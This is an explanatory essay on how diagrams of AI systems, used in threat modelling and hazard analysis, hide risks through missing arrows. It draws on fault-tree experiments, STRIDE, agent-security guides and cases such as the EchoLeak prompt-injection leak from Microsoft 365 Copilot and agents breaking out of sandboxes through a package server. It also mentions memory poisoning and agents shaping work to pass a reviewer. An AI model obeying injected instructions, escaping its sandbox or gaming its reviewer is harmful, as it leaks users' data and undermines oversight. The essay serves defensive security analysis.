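# When diagrams mislead safety analysis of AI systems

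## What a system diagram claims, and where AI developers use one

A system diagram is a simplified drawing of a system's parts and how they affect one another. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long used such drawings to look for hazards before they cause an accident, and people who work on AI safety have borrowed several kinds. The simplest is the box-and-arrow diagram, in which boxes stand for parts and arrows stand for influence or data passing between them. An analyst goes through the drawing and asks what could go wrong at each box and arrow. This works as long as the drawing includes everything that matters, which is harder to ensure for AI systems because two parts that look separate on paper can be copies of one model, and because an AI system can use a connection in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

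### The parts of an AI system

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and a developer can load the same weights onto many machines at once. Each running copy is called an instance. Instances of the same model have the same training history, but each has its own conversation or task and its own record of that work.

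On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models online, describes a model as having no memory between calls. The model can write a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, but other software must carry it out and return the result. That software is the harness, which also gives the model its instructions and sets its limits. A model instance that works through many such steps is an agent.

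The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled meaning. Some developers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the loop that runs the model, while *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, uses both words for everything in the agent except the weights. The broad sense is more useful for reading diagrams, because a box marked "agent" contains both a harness, which may belong to that agent alone, and weights, which other boxes may share.

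Developers commonly run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to keep an agent away from other systems. OpenAI has described the sandbox it used to train and test agents in the first half of 2026. Each run was meant to have its own container, an isolated portion of a computer, with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled the network connection separately from the container, using rules that were stricter for some tasks than others.

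Developers also use a second model to review the first model's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations. It warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight system.

### Boxes, arrows, boundaries and gaps

The computer scientist John Rushby observed in *Compositional Certification for MILS* (2007) that almost all system designs appear as circles and arrows, and that in security work these marks have a force that is "often unconscious". MILS is an approach to building secure systems, including several for the US military.

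An analyst who draws a box is claiming that its contents can be treated as one thing: what happens inside depends only on those contents and the incoming arrows, and affects the outside only through the outgoing arrows. Drawing an arrow is a claim that one box influences another, and leaving one out is a claim that no influence passes there. Drawing a boundary around some of the boxes is a claim that something stays out, although what stays out is often vague. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, point out that analysts use such lines to mark a change of privilege, to record a guess about where an attacker can reach, or merely to show which machines share a local network.

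*Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) turned this reading into a definition. Each box has its own region of memory, and no two regions overlap. An arrow from box P to box Q is a small part of P's region that Q may read. A box may write only to its own region, and may read only that region and the arrows that lead to it. If there is no arrow from P to Q, P can affect Q only through other boxes.

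The same paper uses a worked example to show how useful a gap can be. An encryption device takes readable messages from one network, encrypts their contents and sends them out on another. The address on each message has to stay readable because the second network needs it for delivery. The one rule is that unencrypted content must never reach the second network. If the builders write the device's software as a single program, enforcing the rule depends on all the software in the machine, including the operating system, and somebody has to examine all of it.

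Rushby instead splits the device into a receiving side, a sending side, an encryption unit and a "bypass" that passes on the addresses. No arrow runs directly from the receiving side to the sending side, so everything has to go through either the encryption unit, which is likely to be a standard component, or the bypass, which can be extremely simple. The software on the receiving and sending sides, including both operating systems, can therefore be completely untrusted and doesn't need to be checked.

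The drawback is that the argument now depends on there being no direct connection between the receiving side and the sending side. If content can get from the first to the second by another path, the quality of the encryption makes no difference. Rushby recognized that parts that share hardware can leak information or spread faults to each other. In *From DSS to MILS?* (2011), he called the absence of arrows "often the key decision" in such a design, and required that shared hardware add no arrows or boxes to those in the diagram.

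Causal diagrams in statistics work the same way. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, drew one for a farm experiment in which fumigants kill eelworms and so affect the yield of oats. The drawing has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield, which means those worms cannot harm the oats directly. Pearl noted that all the substantive assumptions in the drawing are negative ones like this, expressed by missing links. He worked out mathematically what follows if the assumptions are true, but explicitly set aside whether they are. A diagram method can therefore be entirely rigorous without testing whether the missing arrows should be there.

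Gaps are also the hardest claims to check. An analyst can check an arrow by testing the connection or reading a log, and a single observed message is enough to prove it. Seeing no messages, even over a long period, doesn't prove a gap. The common methods add to the difficulty because their questions are tied to what the diagram shows. In STRIDE, a widely used list of threat types, each threat applies to certain kinds of element, as Sion and colleagues explain. Tampering, for instance, applies to processes, data stores and data flows. If a flow is missing from the diagram, nothing prompts the analyst to ask whether it could be tampered with, though they may still discover it while examining the boxes at either end.

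Comparing the diagram with the code helps, within limits. Tuma (2021), in *Checking Security Compliance between Models and Code*, notes that fixing the flaws in a design is of limited value if the program does not follow the design, and tests two kinds of automated check on open-source Java projects. On average, one kind caught 65.5% of what it should have caught and the other 94.5%, so even tools made for the purpose missed some of the flows in the code. These figures do not show how often working analysts test a gap in a diagram. We can infer fairly safely, from where the methods direct analysts' attention, that they test gaps less often than anything else on the page.

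### Four artefacts in AI safety work

Security teams usually begin with a data flow diagram. It shows processes, data stores, data flows and external entities (people or systems outside the one under study). Analysts then add trust boundaries, which are lines marking where the level of trust or privilege is supposed to change. Data flow diagrams are popular largely because people can draw one in a short workshop with little training.

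A control structure is a diagram of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) derives hazards from such a diagram. It is based on the view that an accident can happen even when every part works as intended, if the controllers fail to keep the whole system within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI, starting with a simple control loop and leaving systems with several agents for later.

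A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches down into the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities of two failures that must coincide assumes they are independent, which is the same kind of gap as a missing arrow. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against fault trees for their study of AI developers because the method traces harm to the failure of individual parts and assumes there is an identifiable trigger.

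A system card is a document in which a developer describes an AI system, its tests and its safeguards. It is mostly prose, but the prose implies a diagram. For example, saying that agents run in isolated sandboxes amounts to drawing one box per agent with no arrows between them. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together such a diagram, the control structure of a generic AI company, from system cards, safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation.

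### Two agents, a package server and a reviewer

A small example, based on the environment OpenAI described, has two agents, A and B, working on separate tasks in separate sandboxes. Both need packages, the ready-made code that most programs rely on. A package server on the company's internal network keeps copies of public packages, so the agents don't need to contact the internet. (OpenAI designed its containers to get packages this way, and in July 2026 agents broke out to the internet through the package server.) A reviewer model reads each agent's finished work and action log, then sends a verdict to a human engineer.

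A diagram of this system has four boxes. A boundary around each agent represents its sandbox, and a larger boundary around all four boxes represents the internal network. An arrow runs from each agent to the package server for requests, and another runs back for packages. An arrow also runs from each agent to the reviewer. The public internet and the engineer are outside the larger boundary. An arrow runs from the internet to the package server, and another runs from the reviewer to the engineer.

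Each of the four boxes could influence the other three, so there are twelve possible arrows among them. The drawing has six. The other six are claims:

| Missing arrow | What the gap asserts |
|---|---|
| A to B | Nothing that A does affects B's work. |
| B to A | Nothing that B does affects A's work. |
| Reviewer to A | A never learns how the reviewer judges, and so cannot shape its work to pass. |
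| Reviewer to B | The same holds for B. |
| Package server to reviewer | Nothing stored on the server can sway a verdict. |
| Reviewer to package server | The reviewer leaves nothing on the server for an agent to find. |

The larger boundary adds a claim that matters at least as much as these: neither agent can reach the internet.

The lack of an arrow between A and B is not enough to show that they are separate, because the drawn arrows already form a route between them. A sends requests to the package server, and the server sends packages to B. The agents are separate only if no request from A can change what B receives. In Rushby's encryption device, the boxes on such a route were the trusted ones, and the designer gave them narrow functions so that somebody could check them. The package server is in the same position, but an analyst who goes by its label will probably treat it as a supply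 service and never ask whether it can keep two agents apart.

The drawing also has no box for the weights. A, B and the reviewer may all be instances of one model. If so, all three could make the same mistake even if each fully satisfies Rushby's definition and no forbidden data passes anywhere.

### What outsiders can see

AI developers rarely publish the diagrams they work from. Carlucci and colleagues found no public document in which a leading developer sets out its controllers and their powers, so they wrote one for an imaginary company and acknowledged that the running systems remain "largely opaque". When public sources mentioned a safeguard but not who was in charge of it, they treated this as a gap in the sources, not as evidence that nobody was in charge. They also expected other analysts to draw a different structure from the same sources. Even a leaked diagram might leave much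 unclear because, as Sion and colleagues note, some of the assumptions behind a drawing may exist only in the minds of the people who made it.

Outsiders therefore usually have to infer what a diagram showed from the design that the developer says it intended. When harm follows a path missing from the reconstructed diagram, the company's engineers may have overlooked the path, they may have drawn it and judged the risk acceptable, or the outsider may have left it out. OpenAI's description of its sandboxes is helpful because it states in prose what the designers meant to happen, though OpenAI wrote it after the incident, knowing the outcome. Readers can use it to compare the intended design with the events, but it is not evidence that any particular drawing misled anyone at the company.

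## How people read diagrams that leave things out

An incomplete diagram does little harm if its readers notice that something is missing and look for it. Psychologists have used fault trees to test whether people do this. Software researchers have tested whether data flow diagrams help people analyse a program's security. Only a few such experiments exist, and most participants were students.

### A car that fails to start

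In the best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by this problem and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Two other groups answered the same question using trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

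Removing a branch from a drawing has no effect on cars. A reader who allowed for the missing branches would therefore have moved their share of the delays to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average estimates:

| Cause of the delay | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
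|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" if consistent with the full tree | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

When the diagram left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the share of delays that students assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 in every 100, because the missing branches had accounted for 39. It rose only to 14.0. The students spread the remaining 33 or so over the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2.

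The "correct" figures come from other students' guesses, not repair records, and the full tree could have distorted those guesses too. The same researchers found that people blamed a set of problems for about 30% more failures when it appeared as two branches instead of one. But even without the full tree for comparison, the estimates from the two groups with shortened trees can't both be right. Students who could see the battery, fuel and engine branches blamed them for about 86 delays in 100, while students who couldn't see those branches left fewer than 23 in 100 for them and every other unnamed cause combined.

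A second study produced the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. The first mistake will make an analyst work on the wrong causes. The second is more worrying because the analyst may decide that the system is already safe enough.

### Experienced mechanics

The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The figure for "all other problems" should have risen from 6.0 to 44.1, but it reached 21.5. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the way to the figure they should have reached, compared with less than a third for the students.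 With such small groups, though, the difference may not mean much.

A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports the milder reading. Its participants also failed to transfer the full share of the missing categories, but those who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased. Such knowledge may help less with AI systems, since nobody yet has 15 years' experience of how language-model agents fail.

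The people who draw the diagrams can have the same difficulty. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. A box-and-arrow diagram based on their understanding would have lacked an arrow from the cargo compartment to the controls. A reviewer working only from that diagram would have had to think of the arrow unprompted.

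### Why readers don't allow for what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability. People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. The second is ambiguity. If it isn't clear where a cause belongs, a reader may put it under a branch on the page when the designer would have counted it as "other". For example, a reader could count a broken wire between the battery and the starter as a battery problem. The third is credibility. Readers trust the designer to have included everything important, so they assume that little is left over.

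To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was. They also observed which causes people could think of and, separately, how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatened estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity made the problem worse wherever a designer couldn't eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the error, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

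The result for credibility is the most useful one for safety work. If readers went wrong only because they trusted the designer, a note saying "this diagram is incomplete" might be enough to correct them. The students in 1978 had such a note in their instructions, and it didn't correct them. Readers who know that a diagram is incomplete still have to think of what specifically is missing.

This suggests asking reviewers to write down further causes before they estimate anything, and preferably before they see the diagram. Another remedy is to name more things in the drawing. In the 1978 study, people judged a branch to be about as troublesome when it was only mentioned as when it was fully detailed. The large errors came when a branch had no label at all.

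Naming more hazards can make people too worried about unlikely ones. Slovic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in salt by going through all the improbable ways radioactivity could escape. The audience may come away more worried, having never imagined that so many things could go wrong. The same mechanism would explain this reaction, since people tend to overrate a remote hazard that they can easily picture.

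### When data flow diagrams help

Diagrams can still help analysts. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) found a large benefit. They had 24 master's students examine two open-source applications, each made up of several small services that communicate with one another. Each student examined one application per session, in two sessions a week apart. In one session they had the source code and a short written description. In the other they also had a data flow diagram, with labels for security features and links from its items to the relevant lines of code. The researchers randomly chose which students would have the diagram first.

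The students answered six questions, such as which service handles authorization. They averaged 6.75 points out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, and took about 35 minutes either way. Scores rose most on a question about which other services a particular service connects to, from an average of 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. Finding those connections in the code meant recognizing several programming techniques, and most of the students had little experience reading Java. With the diagram, they only had to find the right box and follow the arrows out of it.

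The students were right to trust these diagrams, because a program had extracted them from the code. The questions were also about what the diagrams were designed to show. The experiment therefore measures how much a good diagram helps a reader, but not the harm from trusting one with a missing arrow.

One question did concern something absent, asking whether certain connections were encrypted, and the correct answer was always no. The diagram helped here as well, raising the average from 0.83 to 1.33 out of 2. But the question specified the feature to look for and the connections to check, and a reader has no such prompt when an entire flow is missing. The students also had great difficulty pointing to code that proved the lack of encryption, averaging less than 0.3 out of 2 with or without the diagram. Schneider and colleagues consider showing the absence of a feature the hardest problem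 they identified with these diagrams, partly because somebody has to decide which absent features are worth showing.

Across all six questions, having the diagram did not improve the evidence that students gave. They averaged 2.71 out of 9 with it and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who reported using the links to the code on more than half of the questions scored 315% higher on evidence than those who used the links less. That figure needs some caution because the students decided for themselves whether to use the links, and the more careful ones may have done so more often. The researchers also used the links as the main answer key for evidence, so a student who copied the right link was almost certain to score.

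Even so, these links help an auditor check an arrow without searching the whole program. They don't help with missing arrows, which have no line of code to link to.

### Judging whether a threat is real

Security analysts have to find facts in a program and decide which of the threats on their list are real. The evidence that diagrams help is much weaker for the second task.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student read about two common software tasks, updating a shared code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. For each task they received five real threats and five bogus ones. Some students also had a data flow diagram, some could consult the language model GPT-3.5, some had both and some had neither.

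| Material | Real threats identified (out of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Description and diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Description and language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Description, diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The students with a diagram identified slightly fewer real threats than those without one, whether or not they had the language model. Mbaka and Tuma don't consider the difference major. It was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the pilot is too small to establish that diagrams do harm, though it gives some reason to doubt that they help.

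One of the bogus threats was that an attacker with no special privileges could submit code to the GitHub repository. The researchers counted it as bogus because GitHub lets owners set rules that protect parts of a repository from such changes. A data flow diagram shows the repository and the data going into it but not these rules, so a reader has to learn about them from somewhere else to judge whether the attack would work.

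In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed with an experiment in which 98 students in two countries again had to separate actual threats from fabricated ones. This time the material included sequence diagrams, which show the messages between parts of a system in the order they are sent. The students considered data flow diagrams more useful when sequence diagrams were present, but adding a data flow diagram to a sequence diagram made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats. A data flow diagram might still help someone who has no other diagram, but an organization can't rely on its analysts' opinion of a diagram to tell whether it improves their work.

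### From car engines to AI systems

None of these experiments used a diagram of an AI system, and none removed an arrow from a data flow diagram and counted how many analysts noticed, which would be the most direct test of the problem. The 1978 study shows that people with a partial tree give too little weight to what it omits, compared with people who have a fuller one. Because the study had no group working without a tree, it doesn't show that a partial tree is worse than none.

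It is also unclear how well students represent professional analysts. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) reports a study in which 46 students looked for threats in a health device that detects Covid-19 from recorded coughs. It defends using students by arguing that many software developers also have only a rudimentary knowledge of security. That argument is reasonable for developers who do their own threat analysis, but less convincing for a specialist security team, which has more knowledge, more time and colleagues who may spot an omission. The mechanics, the only professionals in any of these results, had the problem too.

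The omission effect could well be stronger in data flow diagrams than in fault trees. The 1978 participants had to put a number on a branch for "all other problems", so they had to think at least a little about what was missing. A data flow diagram normally has no box for other parts and no arrow for other influences. A reader of the drawing of agents A and B, the package server and the reviewer could check every box and arrow without having to consider the weights that the agents may share.

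If the finding about bare labels carries over, an analyst could improve that drawing with little effort by adding a box marked "shared weights" and a dotted line between A and B marked "not checked". The analyst wouldn't need to know how either might cause trouble. Reviewers might then give these possibilities too much weight, as people did with the divided branches of the fault tree, but they would at least have a reason to investigate them.

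## Data flow diagrams in AI threat models

Security analysts use threat modelling to turn a data flow diagram into a list of threats. They draw the system, ask a fixed set of questions about each part of the drawing, then rank and record the threats they find.

### From a drawing to a list of threats

Microsoft first documented a threat modelling method in 1999. Early versions relied on brainstorming, and their results were hard to repeat and often incomplete. Adam Shostack, who ran the company's process for several years, described their replacement in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008). The newer method is meant for engineers with little security training, who use the six kinds of threat in STRIDE as a guide.

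Suppose a company gives its employees an AI assistant that can read their email and the company's files. A first diagram might have two external entities (an employee and an outside sender), one process (the assistant) and two data stores (the mailbox and the files). Five data flows connect them: the sender's email to the mailbox, the emails and the files that the assistant reads, the employee's question, and the assistant's answer. A trust boundary surrounds everything except the outside sender. The six categories then suggest threats like these:

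| Category | Meaning | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An outside sender poses as a colleague. |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a company file so that the assistant gives a wrong answer. |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | An employee denies having asked for a confidential report. |
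| Information disclosure | Revealing information to the wrong person | The assistant quotes a file that the employee may not open. |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A sender floods the mailbox with huge attachments. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | An outsider gets the assistant to search the company's files. |

Analysts usually consider all six categories for a process, but only spoofing and repudiation for an external entity. For a data store or a data flow, they consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and they add repudiation for a store that holds logs. They therefore have 31 questions to answer for the assistant's diagram: six about the assistant, four about the two external entities, six about the two stores and 15 about the five flows.

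The analyst then ranks the threats. Microsoft once used a scoring scheme called DREAD, which Shostack criticized for adding numbers without defining their scales, which could make a guess look like a calculation. Microsoft's newer AI guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, recommends ranking by impact alone and using likelihood to decide how to respond. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. Ranked by impact, an outsider obtaining company files belongs near the top of the list even if the analyst thinks it unlikely. The team records each threat as it would a software bug and decides what to do about it. It should also check that the final diagram matches the final code.

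This first diagram shows the answer going straight from the assistant to the employee. In practice, an app displays the answer and may load images or other content from the internet. Drawing the app, an outside web server and the flows that connect them adds 17 questions, including whether the flow from the app to the web server could disclose information. Sion and colleagues write that "you can only reason about what you can express," and the first diagram omits the flow that prompts this question.

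### Four kinds of missing information

Sion and colleagues identify four kinds of information that security analysts need but data flow diagrams don't express well. Their example is a hospital system that sends patient data to a cloud service, but diagrams of AI systems have the same four shortcomings.

Analysts draw trust boundaries for several purposes, so it can be unclear what a given boundary stands for. The AI assistant's mailbox is on the trusted side if the boundary shows which machines belong to the company, but strangers wrote some of its contents. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation of STRIDE for generative AI, tries to deal with this ambiguity by having analysts tag "probabilistic trust boundaries" along the path that data takes to the model. Agents add a further difficulty because the same agent can be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another,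 as *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, points out.

The notation also doesn't distinguish data that the recipient runs as code from data that it only stores or passes on. In the hospital diagram, one arrow carries a query that a database will execute, but it looks the same as the arrows that carry health records. Attackers have long exploited confusion between data and code through SQL injection, in which text that someone enters into a web form runs as a database command.

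Language models have a similar weakness because they read instructions and information as one stream of text. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by adding instructions to what the model reads. An attacker can type the instructions into a chatbot (direct injection) or leave them in a document, web page or email for a model to find (indirect injection). Shostack's website has a harmless example, a comment asking any language model that summarizes the page to recommend his training courses. In *PHANTOM-B* (2026), his guide to threats from language models, he calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". Programmers can block SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but ordinary language has no such separation. Analysts should therefore assume that any arrow into a language model might carry commands.

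A third kind of missing information is the protection a system gets from its underlying technology. The hospital relies on an encrypted network connection, which its diagram shows only as a note on an arrow. An AI assistant may rely on the model's training to ignore instructions in documents, a filter that looks for malicious text, and rules about which outside servers an app may contact. Diagrams don't normally include boxes for these protections, but an analyst who calls an arrow safe may be relying on all of them.

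A protection can work as designed and still cover less than people assume. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay on their users' behalf. AP2's digital signatures prevent anyone from altering a purchase after approval, but they don't protect the product listings and messages that an agent reads beforehand. An attacker who manipulates those can obtain a valid signature on a purchase the user didn't intend.

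Data flow diagrams also show little about where each part of a system runs and who operates it. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, by Shostack, distinguishes between models that a company trains itself, models that it downloads and runs, and models on another firm's servers. The assistant's box looks the same in all three cases, although the third sends the text of emails and files outside the company. Aviv and colleagues found that they had to distinguish five ways of deploying AP2 in their analysis, each of which added at least one new threat. For example, if one service handles payment credentials for many merchants and doesn't record which merchant each credential belongs to, one merchant may be able to obtain the credentials of another merchant's customers.

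### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a user's email and files much like the assistant in the example. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), but there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

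In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public information. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. The resulting answer caused the employee's app to send some of the material to an outside server, without the employee having to click on anything.

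Copilot could act on the messages it read, and it had access to files that their senders couldn't open. This made the arrow from the mailbox to Copilot a risk, even though it looked harmless. The arrow carried messages that the employee was entitled to read, from a store inside the company, to help answer the employee's own question, and reading them would be routine in ordinary software. Security engineers call a program in Copilot's position a confused deputy, because an attacker tricks it into using its greater privileges on the attacker's behalf. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the security organization OWASP, warns that AI agents are vulnerable when they can't tell legitimate requests from injected instructions.

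The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a route for sending data out. An assistant with only two of these couldn't leak files in this way. Analysts who apply STRIDE one element at a time may find each of the three acceptable and never consider them together.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers' instructions causing a real product to leak data. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, so the novelty seems to be that EchoLeak didn't require the user to click anything.

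The public account of EchoLeak doesn't establish that a bad diagram misled Microsoft, because it doesn't cover how the company's engineers drew or analysed Copilot. They had built a filter to catch hostile instructions in emails, so they evidently knew about that risk. They had also restricted the links that Copilot could show and the servers that the app could contact. The attack got past all three protections. EchoLeak is good evidence that a routine-looking arrow can carry commands and that the protections behind it can fail together, but it isn't evidence that anyone forgot to draw the arrow.

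### When a simple diagram is enough

Shostack replied to Sion and colleagues in *Threat Model Thursday*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He recommended their paper but objected to asking whether data flow diagrams are "enough", because the question assumes that one definition of enough could suit everyone.

His earlier work explains why he defends simple diagrams over more precise ones that engineers might not use. Some of Microsoft's methods had nine or even eleven steps, and in 2008 he thought most people using them had received no more than two hours of training in the previous few years. He later wrote *DFD3*, a specification for data flow diagrams, which he calls "aggressively simple" because it puts ease of learning ahead of expressiveness.

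Sion and colleagues accept much of this and acknowledge that a richer notation would be harder to adopt. But they complain that simple diagrams leave too much to the knowledge of the people doing the analysis, so another team might not reach the same findings.

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack argues that data flow diagrams need no extension for language models. Instead, he gives analysts eight more things to consider wherever a language model appears, including prompt injection, problems with training data and over-reliance on the model's output. This seems a reasonable answer to the confusion between data and code, because an analyst who asks how someone could inject a prompt will look at the arrows leading into the language model, and doesn't need a special kind of arrow.

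But asking more questions about the boxes does little to reveal a part that nobody drew. An analyst could consider all eight threats for the assistant and still miss the app's connection to an outside server. Shostack's 2008 list of open research questions included how to find important links that are in the code but missing from the model.

How complete a data flow diagram must be depends on its purpose. A simple diagram is enough for a team that wants to find common problems quickly and fix them. It is not enough to support a claim that confidential files cannot leave the company, because that claim depends on the diagram showing every data flow. Shostack doesn't claim that a simple diagram can support this. When a reviewer asked him for evidence that Microsoft's approach was the right one, he answered that he claimed only that it was useful.

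### Guides written for AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, several organizations published threat modelling guides for AI agents that add to the list of parts analysts should draw. OWASP provides a reference architecture, a general diagram of an agent's model, tools, memory and supporting services that analysts can compare with their own system. It treats memory and tools as the two main new routes for attack. For instance, an attacker who plants false information in an agent's long-term memory can influence work the agent does much later. *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 presentation at the TROOPERS security conference, divides an agent into zones, including planning, tools and memory, and requires a trust boundary wherever one zone passes something to another.

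A reference architecture is probably the most direct remedy for boxes missing from a diagram, because it lists parts the analyst may have forgotten, but it can't show unusual connections in a particular system. Microsoft therefore advises teams to analyse the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in design documents. It also reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries.

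MAESTRO, which Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, organizes the analysis by layers. The original seven range from the underlying model to the wider environment in which agents interact, and analysts look for threats within and between them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for public review in June, expands the framework to ten layers. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but chose not to build its own guide around it, partly because formal methods can put off newcomers. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, a Cloud Security Alliance post introducing a tool that automates MAESTRO, gives some support to that concern. It reports that most teams read the framework, agreed with it and went back to their usual code scanners.

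Other researchers have changed the questions analysts ask. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, and uses AI models to read the diagrams and propose threats. This could save work, but a model that reads only the diagram has the same limit as a human reader. *MATRA* (2026) starts with what the organization wants to protect and what harm it fears, then works backwards to the events that could cause that harm. For the email assistant, the analyst would first ask how confidential files could leave the company. That question could lead the analyst to the app's outside connection even if the first diagram left it out, so this approach usefully complements going through the elements one by one.

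### What the guides find and miss

There has been little testing of these guides, and most of it says more about what they mention than about what analysts find with them. The most relevant practical test used older methods. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods from 2024 to a real business system that uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. Its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers concentrated on the parts that use AI and compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, of which nine were relevant:

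| Risk | AI-as-a-Service framework (based on STRIDE) | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoning of data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Excessive use of computing resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Weaknesses in outside models and software | Missed | Missed | Missed |
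| Unsafe handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Giving the model too much power | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaking the developer's instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection in a system built to read email from outsiders. An alert analyst could have listed it under elevation of privilege, as in the last row of the assistant's threats, but the method didn't direct analysts to look for it. All three methods missed unsafe handling of output, which was the other half of EchoLeak. These results come from only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks. An incomplete method can still teach a team something. Of the seven members of the company's development team who reviewed the findings, one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

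Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, cover more guides but provide weaker evidence. They scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic guidance scored highest, at 65.3%. They used generative AI to draw up the threats, with expert review, and scored only what the frameworks' documents cover. They report that no framework covers a majority of any category of threats, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 65.3% unless the scale gives substantial credit for little or no coverage. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) finds that another OWASP guide doesn't cover threats that arise only when individually safe agents work together.

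Aviv and colleagues also tried out attacks. They used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system and demonstrated all eight on it. The demonstrations show that these threats are technically possible, though some depend on weaknesses a careful operator might avoid. They don't show how many threats MAESTRO missed. Aviv and colleagues also compared their list with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. This comparison can reveal threats that only one method found, but not threats that both missed.

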